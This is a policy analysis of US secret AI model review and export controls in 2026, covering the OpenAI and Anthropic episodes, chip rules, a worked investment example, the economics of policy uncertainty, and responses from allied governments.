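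The government has good reasons to keep parts of the scheme secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials fear most. The trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave the government for national security purposes. If the names were published, competitors would learn who buys from whom, and spies would learn which organisations hold accounts worth stealing.

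These reasons do not easily justify keeping the procedure secret. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning how long a review lasts, which official decides or whether a company can contest the result. The United States publishes its export licensing procedure while keeping individual applications confidential, and it could treat model reviews the same way. The government maintains that the seven pages mix procedure and secrets too closely to separate. It may be right, but only a judge who read them could check.

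### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, argues that several steps have together created a licence, because officials now set the standards a model must meet, decide who gets it early and say when the public can have it. Developers comply because they saw Commerce take Anthropic's models off the market, and the same could happen to them.

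Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Even before OpenAI received its request, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) wrote that the order was voluntary in form but had mandatory implications.

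Much of this argument holds for GPT-5.6. Officials asked OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. The threat was also credible, since Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter within hours of not agreeing to withdraw Fable 5. A chief executive considering the government's request on 24 June would have understood the threat even if no one mentioned the letter.

But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why that cooperation began. It may explain why OpenAI went as far as accepting a preview limited to a list of approved customers, a new arrangement that it disliked.

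Companies also have ordinary reasons to take part. The law firm Steptoe suggests that developers who accept federal screening may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to government agencies faster. Free testing by specialists with access to classified intelligence can find flaws the developer missed. If a model is later used in a serious attack, its developer would also want to be able to say that the government had examined it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, when nobody was threatening them with export controls.

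Seeing what happens when a developer refuses would distinguish these motives. The closest case is Anthropic's experience in June. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration was "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", which fairly describes the dispute over withdrawing Fable 5. But the dispute does not show that Anthropic was punished for avoiding a review, since the company says it had worked with officials on testing and had their approval to launch.

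In one respect, voluntary review is worse for developers than licensing. An export licence states what its holder may do and for how long, even if BIS can revoke it, while a developer that completes a voluntary review gets no comparable document. The White House insists that it granted OpenAI no permission, which implies that OpenAI has none to rely on if officials change their minds.

The order's statement that it does not create a licensing requirement is a weaker objection to the critics than the evidence about OpenAI's motives, because the critics are describing how officials behave, and the statement leaves officials' other powers intact. It would count for more if a developer had declined a request and released its model without consequences. In July, the Congressional Research Service advised Congress to consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' compliance with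 the voluntary scheme. Some members have since proposed putting a review into law.

It is therefore reasonable to call the handling of GPT-5.6 de facto licensing, because OpenAI had a model ready for general release and held it until officials were satisfied. It is less clear that the United States has a licensing system, which would require officials to treat similar models alike and developers to expect to wait each time. The messages up to 17 September suggest that the practice continued, but the rules that would show whether it is systematic are in the seven pages the government will not release.

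### What the secrecy means abroad

Allied governments have had to plan without seeing the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. More than two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents laboratories from sharing models with foreign governments.

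*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. If the framework forbids early sharing, British officials need to negotiate with Washington; otherwise, they need to persuade Anthropic.

The available evidence suggests there is no blanket ban on pre-release access. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, a month after the framework took its final form. It also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to its December report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. The omission of Mythos 5.1 therefore looks more like an exception than the start of a policy. But Washington may have approved each case separately, and if so, AISI's access to the next model depends on a decision it has no part in. If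 AISI cannot tell which is true, it will have trouble planning its staff and computers around a launch.

Foreign customers also can't be sure when they will get a new model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* reports that OpenAI said on 8 July it was expanding its preview of GPT-5.6 globally. OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. A Dutch hospital outside the preview would have got GPT-5.6 at the same time as most American customers, but up to thirteen days after the first approved partners. That wait is short, but nothing published guarantees that the next one will be as short, or that the general release will include foreign customers on the first day.

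The order gives some idea of who comes first. It tells officials to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and gives "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples. That priority is sensible for a programme to protect the American homeland, but a small hospital in Ohio could be using a model to find security flaws in its network while a Dutch hospital waits, even though criminals with a similar model could attack either one.

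Early access for Americans can still help the Dutch hospital. If an American partner finds a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker publishes a fix, the hospital can install it without access to the model. But this doesn't help with flaws in the hospital's own systems or in software that only Dutch hospitals use. To prepare for those, the hospital would need to know roughly when a powerful model was coming and whether it could have the model before attackers did. The only published timetable is a 30-day limit on a review that may not take place.

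## Strict rules and unpredictable rules: why the difference matters to a foreign buyer

A foreign buyer can plan around a strict rule if the rule is clear and stays in place. If Washington barred every foreign bank from the most capable American models for the next five years, a bank in Lisbon would miss out on useful tools, but it would know to build on another supplier's model. Planning is harder if the bank can use an American model today but cannot tell whether it will still have access next year. It may spend heavily on a system that stops working, or pass up a good one because it fears losing access.

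Some critics of the June 2026 order did not object to strictness. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called the actual arrangement an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, who called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and more damaging than Biden's controls on chips and model weights. Khan had served in the administration that wrote those controls, and the "almost complete moratorium" on new models that Khan described ended within two weeks. But a software trade group whose members include leading AI companies also asked for a formal process instead of one-off decisions.

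### The parts of unpredictability

Policy is unpredictable when those affected by a rule cannot foresee how it will apply to them. This unpredictability has five parts, and the bank in Lisbon would want to know about each before signing a contract.

- Scope is what the rule covers: which models, which users, which countries, and whether using a model over the internet counts.
- Timing is when the rule starts or changes, and how much warning people get.
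- Grounds are the reasons for which officials impose a restriction, make an exception or lift it. A bank that knows them can judge its own chances and perhaps do something to qualify.
- Duration is how long a restriction or a permission lasts.
- The chance of appeal is whether a customer can get another official or a judge to look at the decision again, soon enough to matter.

How strict a rule is doesn't determine how predictable it is. The AI Diffusion Rule's ban on sending advanced chips to Russia was strict and left little doubt about who could have them. Foreign access to Fable 5 has been generous since July, but Commerce kept the power to restore the controls and published no criteria for doing so.

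No government can remove all the uncertainty, because nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do. But officials could still announce in advance how they would respond to a given danger, so that a foreign buyer, such as a bank, would know what to expect if it arose.

When officials do not publish the reasons for their decisions, outsiders try to predict those decisions from news about the officials. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had fallen out over the response to AI, while two of the main architects of the administration's AI policy were leaving or stepping back. A company with lobbyists in Washington can make some use of such news, but the bank in Lisbon has no good way to forecast decisions from it.

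Lawyers could not have told a foreign buyer much about the chances of an appeal either. Just Security argued that the courts would immediately obstruct an AI model permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But Lutnick withdrew the June order before any judge had ruled on it.

### What changed between January 2025 and December 2026

The table covers chips as well as models because a foreign buyer has to judge Washington's likely behaviour from its whole record on AI. The last column lists the parts that each change altered or made harder to predict, and marks the one change that mainly made a rule clearer.

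| Date | Change | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on chips and closed model weights | Scope |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule and promises another | Scope, timing, duration |
| July 2025 | President Trump creates a programme to promote exports of American AI | Grounds |
| 29 August 2025 | BIS announces the end of open-ended permission for two South Korean companies' chip plants in China | Duration |
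| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates | Scope, timing |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year after a deal with China | Scope, grounds, duration |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS stops presuming denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau | Grounds |
| February–March 2026 | BIS sends a new AI rule to the White House, then withdraws it | Timing |
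| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that chip controls cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Scope (clearer) |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of models above a secret threshold | Scope, timing, appeal |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce requires a licence for any foreigner to use two Anthropic models | All five |
| 26 June 2026 | Commerce lets selected American organisations use one of them, Mythos 5 | Scope, grounds, duration |
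| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request | All five |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models | Scope, timing, duration |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House announces that its review framework is complete but does not publish it | Scope, timing, grounds, appeal |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months | Duration |
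| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips to five more countries and repeals the Diffusion Rule | Scope, timing, grounds |

About as many of these changes loosened the rules as tightened them. That would reassure a buyer worried only about strict rules, but it does little to help one who has to commit money for several years. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend in chip policy, with BIS expanding its controls on China since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". An exception to that trend came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. A buyer in an allied country has no comparable trend to go by.

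The Diffusion Rule gave companies about four months to prepare for most of its requirements and a year for the rest, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Companies that had prepared on time then saw the government abandon the rule two days before the first deadline. Dropping it by announcement also created doubt about other rules it had affected, including a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips. That requirement covered companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the rollback left the requirement's status ambiguous. BIS took a year to confirm that it still applied.

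The affiliates rule shows how the grounds for a control can change. BIS lists foreign companies that others may not supply with certain goods without a licence, and in September 2025 it extended those restrictions to businesses at least half owned by companies on the list. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, and in return China suspended new controls of its own on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes. A company that saw the rule only as a security measure might not have followed the negotiations that led to its suspension. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on the day the first suspension ended, prolonged the pause only until 10 January 2027.

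The export programme of July 2025 conflicted with the June order. According to Axios, the programme was supposed to bundle infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies and partners, and to give participating American companies faster licence reviews. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the sudden removal of the best models from foreign use showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme.

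Some people expected the controls. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) mentions a warning, made when Trump signed the June order, that voluntary review would in practice become compulsory preapproval. But even a customer who believed that warning could not have known when a model would go offline, or for how long.

### What the risk is worth to a bank in Lisbon

In an invented example, a bank is considering spending €10 million to build an American model into its fraud checks. The model would bring in €5 million a year for four years, a net gain of €10 million. A weaker model from another supplier would cost the same to install and bring in €4 million a year over the same period, a net gain of €6 million. If access is secure, the bank should buy the American model.

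Now suppose that at the start of each year, including the first, there is a 10% chance that Washington ends the bank's access for good. The bank has already spent its €10 million and cannot get any of it back.

| When access ends | Chance | Total return (€ million) | Net gain (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 10% | 0 | −10 |
| Start of year 2 | 9% | 5 | −5 |
| Start of year 3 | 8.1% | 10 | 0 |
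| Start of year 4 | 7.3% | 15 | 5 |
| Not within four years | 65.6% | 20 | 10 |

The probability-weighted average of the outcomes is about €5.5 million, so the weaker model is now the better choice. If *p* is the chance of keeping access each year, the American model's expected return is 5 × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴). That equals the weaker model's €16 million when *p* is about 0.913, so the bank should switch to the weaker model once the yearly chance of losing access exceeds about 8.7%.

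A strict rule can do less harm than an unpredictable one. If Washington reliably barred the bank from uses worth a tenth of the benefit, the American model would bring in €4.5 million a year and net €8 million, and the bank would still choose it. The rule could remove up to a fifth of the benefit before the weaker model became as good a choice. A 10% yearly risk of losing everything costs the bank, on average, as much as a reliable rule that removes about 23% of the benefit.

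The example leaves out several things, some of which matter a great deal. Leaving out discounting, which treats future money as worth less than money today, makes little difference. A discount rate of 10% a year raises the break-even risk only to about 9.2%.

With a fallback supplier, the American model would again be the better choice. Suppose the bank could move to the weaker model for another €2 million whenever it lost the American one. Its expected gain would be about €8.4 million, even with a 10% yearly risk of losing access. Unpredictable access therefore justifies keeping a second supplier ready at a much lower level of risk than it justifies giving up the first.

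Access may also come back after a cut. If the benefit arrives evenly through the year, an eighteen-day cut like the one in June would cost the bank about €250,000. Even with a cut like that every year, the American model would net about €9 million. A real cut could do more damage, because a bank has to keep checking for fraud while it waits for a licence.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of permanently losing access, so the 10% figure is an assumption. The June order cut allied users off from Fable 5, but they got it back. If a buyer thinks the real chance is 2%, this risk does not justify leaving an American supplier.

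### Why uncertainty makes companies wait

The bank can also put off the decision. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, analysed this choice in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). A company that cannot undo an investment gains information by waiting but gives up what it would have earned in the meantime. Bernanke derived what he called the "bad news principle", under which only the possible bad outcomes affect whether a company should wait. Waiting helps because it lets the company avoid an investment it would regret, and it would not regret investing early if the news turned out good.

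Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a simple example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and then stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building now has an expected gain of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the owner should wait. For the same reason, the bank might hold off on the American model even if the expected gain from adopting it were positive and higher than the gain from the weaker model.

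In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão measured such effects on China's exports to the United States. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it already paid the low tariffs that most countries paid, but Congress voted every year on whether to take them away. Losing them would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 4% to 31%. Joining largely removed that threat but barely changed the tariffs that exporters paid.

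The threatened tariff increase was much larger for some products than for others. Handley and Limão compared them and found that exports grew faster where the threat had been greater. They estimated that removing the threat explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005, and that American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. China was also reforming its own economy in those years, which could also have raised exports. Comparing products reduces that problem but cannot rule out reforms that happened to help the most threatened products.

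Their earlier study, *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (2015), examines a case closer to an ally's position. Portuguese exporters already faced low or no tariffs in much of Europe before Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, but membership made that access secure. Handley and Limão found that the added security accounted for much of the growth their model predicted in the number of Portuguese exporters and their sales.

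Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello, Patrick Molligo and colleagues studied the opposite change, a rise in uncertainty, in *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (2020). They measured uncertainty using newspaper articles, companies' earnings calls, and swings in tariff rates. Companies whose managers talked more about uncertain trade policy later invested less than others. They estimate that the tariff disputes of 2018 lowered US business investment by roughly 1 to 2%. Tariffs were also rising that year, and it is hard to separate the fear of a higher tariff from uncertainty about it.

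### How far the tariff evidence applies to AI

A company that adapts its software, trains its staff and satisfies its regulators for one model has spent money it cannot fully recover, much like an exporter that builds a sales network abroad. The Portuguese case suggests that current access is worth more when it is secure, even if the access itself does not change.

The tariff figures do not apply to AI models. Losing access to a model is worse than paying a higher tariff, since an exporter facing a 31% tariff can still sell some goods, while the bank in Lisbon would get no answers. But a customer can often move to another model in weeks or months, whereas an exporter that loses its main market may need years to find a new one. Waiting is also more harmful in AI. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so a bank that waits a year for the rules to settle may fall several models behind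 its competitors.

Chinese exporters also knew more about the risk they faced than foreign users of American models do. The exporters could look up the threatened tariff and knew when Congress would vote. Foreign users don't know when the next restriction will come or what form it is likely to take. That probably makes them more cautious, but economists have no series of past cutoffs from which to estimate how much more. Based on the tariff studies, it is reasonable to expect unpredictable access to discourage some investment in American models, but the studies don't show whether the effect is 1% or 30%.

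### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government can change a friendly country's standing through rules such as the chip rule, as well as through private letters about single models. On 19 November BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Thailand, which is a US treaty ally. All five had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, which the government had dropped, along with its chip caps, eighteen months earlier. They now faced a restriction that most other middle-tier countries did not.

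The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the choice by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". There was evidence for this in Southeast Asia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its local subsidiary found that chips were missing from the server racks.

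The case against Brazil is less clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says BIS never explained why it grouped the country with four Southeast Asian hubs, and suggests that a project under construction at the port of Pecém may be the reason. If so, Brazil might get off the list by dealing with that project. But Brazilian officials would have to guess that it was the reason, because the stated ground is a general risk.

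The Commerce Secretary may also add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Portugal is not on the list, but a Portuguese company planning a data centre cannot check its country's position because there is no published measure of diversion risk.

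New rules can also surprise data centres that serve Chinese customers. Until November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, American export controls did not stop a data centre from renting out computing power to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence. Under the new rule, a data centre that already supplies large amounts of computing power to such customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal. An operator in Malaysia could therefore face questions about business that it had reason to think was allowed.

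Even so, the chip rule is more predictable than the June order in most respects. It is public, names the countries and sets a numerical threshold for the data-centre control. It protects some shipments already on their way, and a buyer can apply for a licence under a known procedure. The rule is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that calling the rule "interim final" let Commerce skip much of the usual process, a route agencies often reserve for emergencies.

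The affected governments mostly responded by offering to cooperate. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres and said the country did not want to be a hub for moving American chips to China. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The phrase resembles "trusted partners" from the G7 talks, and neither has been defined.

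### The case for discretion

A government has good reasons not to commit itself to advance notice and public comment. Amazon raised its concerns about Fable 5 only two days after the model's release. If officials were right about the danger, they could not wait for public comments, which will take 60 days for the chip rule. Advance notice would also have given hostile users time to get what they wanted from the model before the deadline. Chip smugglers can stock up during a notice period, which is a reason to bring a chip control into force at once.

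This argument supports the June order better than the chip rule. BIS had said in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and had been restricting chips for China since 2022, so officials had years to notice that Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not buy. The Megaspeed allegations made an existing problem more urgent. BIS could have published a proposal earlier and limited immediate action to the countries with the strongest evidence of smuggling.

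Companies can also design around clear limits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips above certain performance levels in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to stay within the limits, and BIS had to rewrite them a year later. The new rule targets another workaround, data centres in third countries, and companies will adjust to its threshold too. BIS counts "linked" data centres together so that operators cannot split a large customer among several sites, and Morrison Foerster already advises operators to consider keeping customers based in China or other embargoed countries separate from their other customers.

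Most of this evasion is legal, so enforcement alone can't easily stop it. A government that can add a country or a product overnight makes evasion riskier to plan, but it makes honest planning riskier too. The case for keeping some flexibility is strongest for the scope of the rules, since that is what evaders exploit. The government could still tell the bank in Lisbon how to contest a mistake, because that would not help anyone build a chip just under the limit.

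Defenders of the June order can also point to how quickly it ended. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce lifted the controls after a review of the security concerns. The episode lasted eighteen days, while formally repealing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. Officials who can act by letter can undo a mistake the same way, and an ally would much rather have a bad decision reversed in June than wait until November of the following year for a better rule.

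Chatham House took the opposite view, arguing that the reversals sent confusing signals to markets and were "not a win for security". Both views can be right. The June episode showed buyers that a cutoff can happen without warning and can also end quickly, so they should expect cutoffs to be more frequent but shorter than they had assumed. In the bank's calculation, short cutoffs do little harm and permanent ones do a lot, so the quick reversal should have reassured it somewhat. The reversal would have been more reassuring if Commerce had explained what evidence changed its mind. Without that explanation, the bank cannot tell whether officials corrected an error, accepted a better safeguard or struck a deal with Anthropic that another developer might not get.

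Officials who gave up their discretion to act after a model's release might also write stricter rules, because they would have to prepare for the worst case beforehand. They might, for example, bar foreigners from whole classes of models. A predictable rule is better for the bank only if it is not much stricter than the one it replaces, so the bank might be worse off. With a 5% yearly risk of losing access, the American model still nets the bank about €7.6 million on average. A reliable rule that removed a quarter of the model's benefit would leave only €5 million, and the bank would buy the weaker model.

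## What allied governments and companies did in response

Allied governments had to respond publicly within days of losing access to Fable 5, and most began with speeches. Fewer committed to funding or legislation, and several of the largest commitments were already in preparation before the 12 June order.

### Three kinds of trust

A Dutch hospital that relies on an American model has to trust that the developer can keep the model working and the service running. It has to trust that the developer will keep serving it, since a company can drop a customer when its interests change. It also has to trust that the US government will let the developer provide the service.

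Allies remained confident in American competence after June. Officials had acted because they thought Fable 5 was dangerously capable. Amazon's finding raised doubts about the safeguards, but the complaints from abroad were about losing access to the model.

Companies' goodwill is harder to judge. Anthropic argued against the order and restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, but in September it withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI without saying why. Companies can restrict access without any government involvement. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, gives the example of SpaceX, which set its own limits on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service.

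The June order mainly raised doubts about whether Washington would let US companies serve foreign customers, even when the companies wanted to. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and could not. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that organisations' plans for supplier failure had not covered this case, because a provider cannot reverse a withdrawal that the law requires.

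Europeans had seen a smaller case of lost access to US technology before. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Khan reportedly lost access to a Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to end his access. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service.

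American cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers who fear being cut off. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. These promises are good evidence of goodwill and could slow a cutoff, but they can't prevent one because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

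Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans overreacted, because the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. That is a good reason to doubt that Washington would cut off Europe's access to US models in a trade dispute. It is less reassuring about a repeat of June, when allies lost access because of a security scare that had nothing to do with them. A promise never to coerce allies would not have prevented that loss. According to Social Cyber, Washington had not consulted its NATO allies or its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

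### Brussels, Paris and Berlin

The European Commission first responded on 14 June, saying the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At the G7 summit three days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models. In both statements, the Commission asked for access to American AI rather than threatening to stop using it.

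The Commission had already published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not decided who would pay (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

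One of the laws it proposes, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest would require full control of the supply chain, free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for sensitive work, so a Dutch ministry might have to replace an American service with a European one. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. Meyers (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, worries instead that reducing dependence is only half the problem, since Europe's economy also lags behind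 America's.

In her annual policy speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said that Europe need not develop frontier AI to get the most value from it, which suggests that the June order had not convinced the Commission that Europe needed its own frontier model. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when her speech described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The initiatives listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) include talks with the main frontier laboratories, work on testing models, and industrial AI for health, transport and defence, but no European frontier model.

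**France.** President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, and Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for president in 2027, both said that a country dependent on others' technology can be unplugged. None of these statements came with funding. Mistral, the leading French developer, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion in private money, but the report appeared four days after the order, too soon for the order to have started talks on that scale. In its clearest decision that month, the French government favoured Washington by dropping its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply pact.

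German Chancellor Merz said Europe needed to catch up and hoped for intensive coordination with Washington, according to The National. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Germany also signed Pax Silica in June, as GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes.

In late June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Hosting the company there would solve less than it seems to, because US export controls could still apply to its model weights.

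### Britain and Canada

In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for national defence.

The British government was already investing in AI. It had committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in April it launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies. In June it announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer, but work on that plan probably began before the US rules changed, since plans of that size usually take more than a few days to prepare.

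The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports another project in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British consortium training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and cite a trade report dated 9 June. If this is the same project, it too predates the order. It is also unlikely to reach the frontier, because a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

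Canada is the clearest example of an ally that acted after June. On 29 October it announced that it would buy a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company, for up to C$1.6 billion. Cohere is effectively acquiring Aleph Alpha, Germany's leading AI developer. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputer network on 30 October. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Canada is also funding a public AI supercomputer under a C$890 million programme, but it has not yet chosen who will build it.

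In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) also promised to work together on models and on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". A Canadian company can use the Cohere stake and the supercomputer membership, but this cooperation is still only a promise. A bank in Toronto could run a Cohere model on Canadian computers while another order like the one in June was in force, if it found the model good enough.

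### Japan, South Korea and the Emirates

Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for more than two-thirds of disclosed national investment in sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state can keep using without another state's permission. That figure comes from an index that the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, published in April 2026, before the June order. Japan builds domestic models and computing power as a fallback for selected uses and otherwise relies on global supply chains.

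No new Japanese or South Korean funding after the order appears in Nolan's account of the first reactions or in Woodward and Rogoyski's August review of national programmes. South Korea might have had particular reason to react because of the dispute over SK Telecom's access to Mythos.

The Emirates went furthest in bargaining with Washington. They have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and have agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus. In exchange, they accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. After the two governments met this spring, officials called the American promise of continued chip supplies "ironclad", according to Chavez.

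That promise covered chips, not models, so it did not protect Emirati users of Fable 5, who lost access in June along with everyone else. A partner that wants secure access to models has to ask for it separately.

### Pax Silica

Washington announced Pax Silica in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates all signed before the EU, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors authorised the EU's entry in early June, without a debate in the European Parliament. France had dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

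The Commission had signed by 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing. He mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but Reiners writes that he came home "empty-handed".

The order did not stop the EU from joining Pax Silica, an American-led pact. This is only weak evidence against the idea that allies were rushing to move away from the United States, because the decision to join was nearly complete when the order came and Europe needs minerals and chips whichever models it uses. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers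 where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells technology those governments could use, but the description fits what the EU did.

### What a partner can do

A government that wants its hospitals to keep working through another cutoff has four main choices, and it can combine them.

| Choice | Cost | Capability gap | Remaining dependence on US chips |
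|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate for access | Little money, but concessions on security, China or trade | None while access lasts | Complete, and the model is American too |
| Contract with several suppliers | A second integration and regular tests of switching | Small between leading American models, larger with a European one | High, since nearly all providers run on them |
| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national service | Large on difficult cyber tasks, small or none on much routine work | Needed to start and expand, but installed chips keep running |
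| Build a sovereign frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Likely to widen | High, because national programmes import most of their chips |

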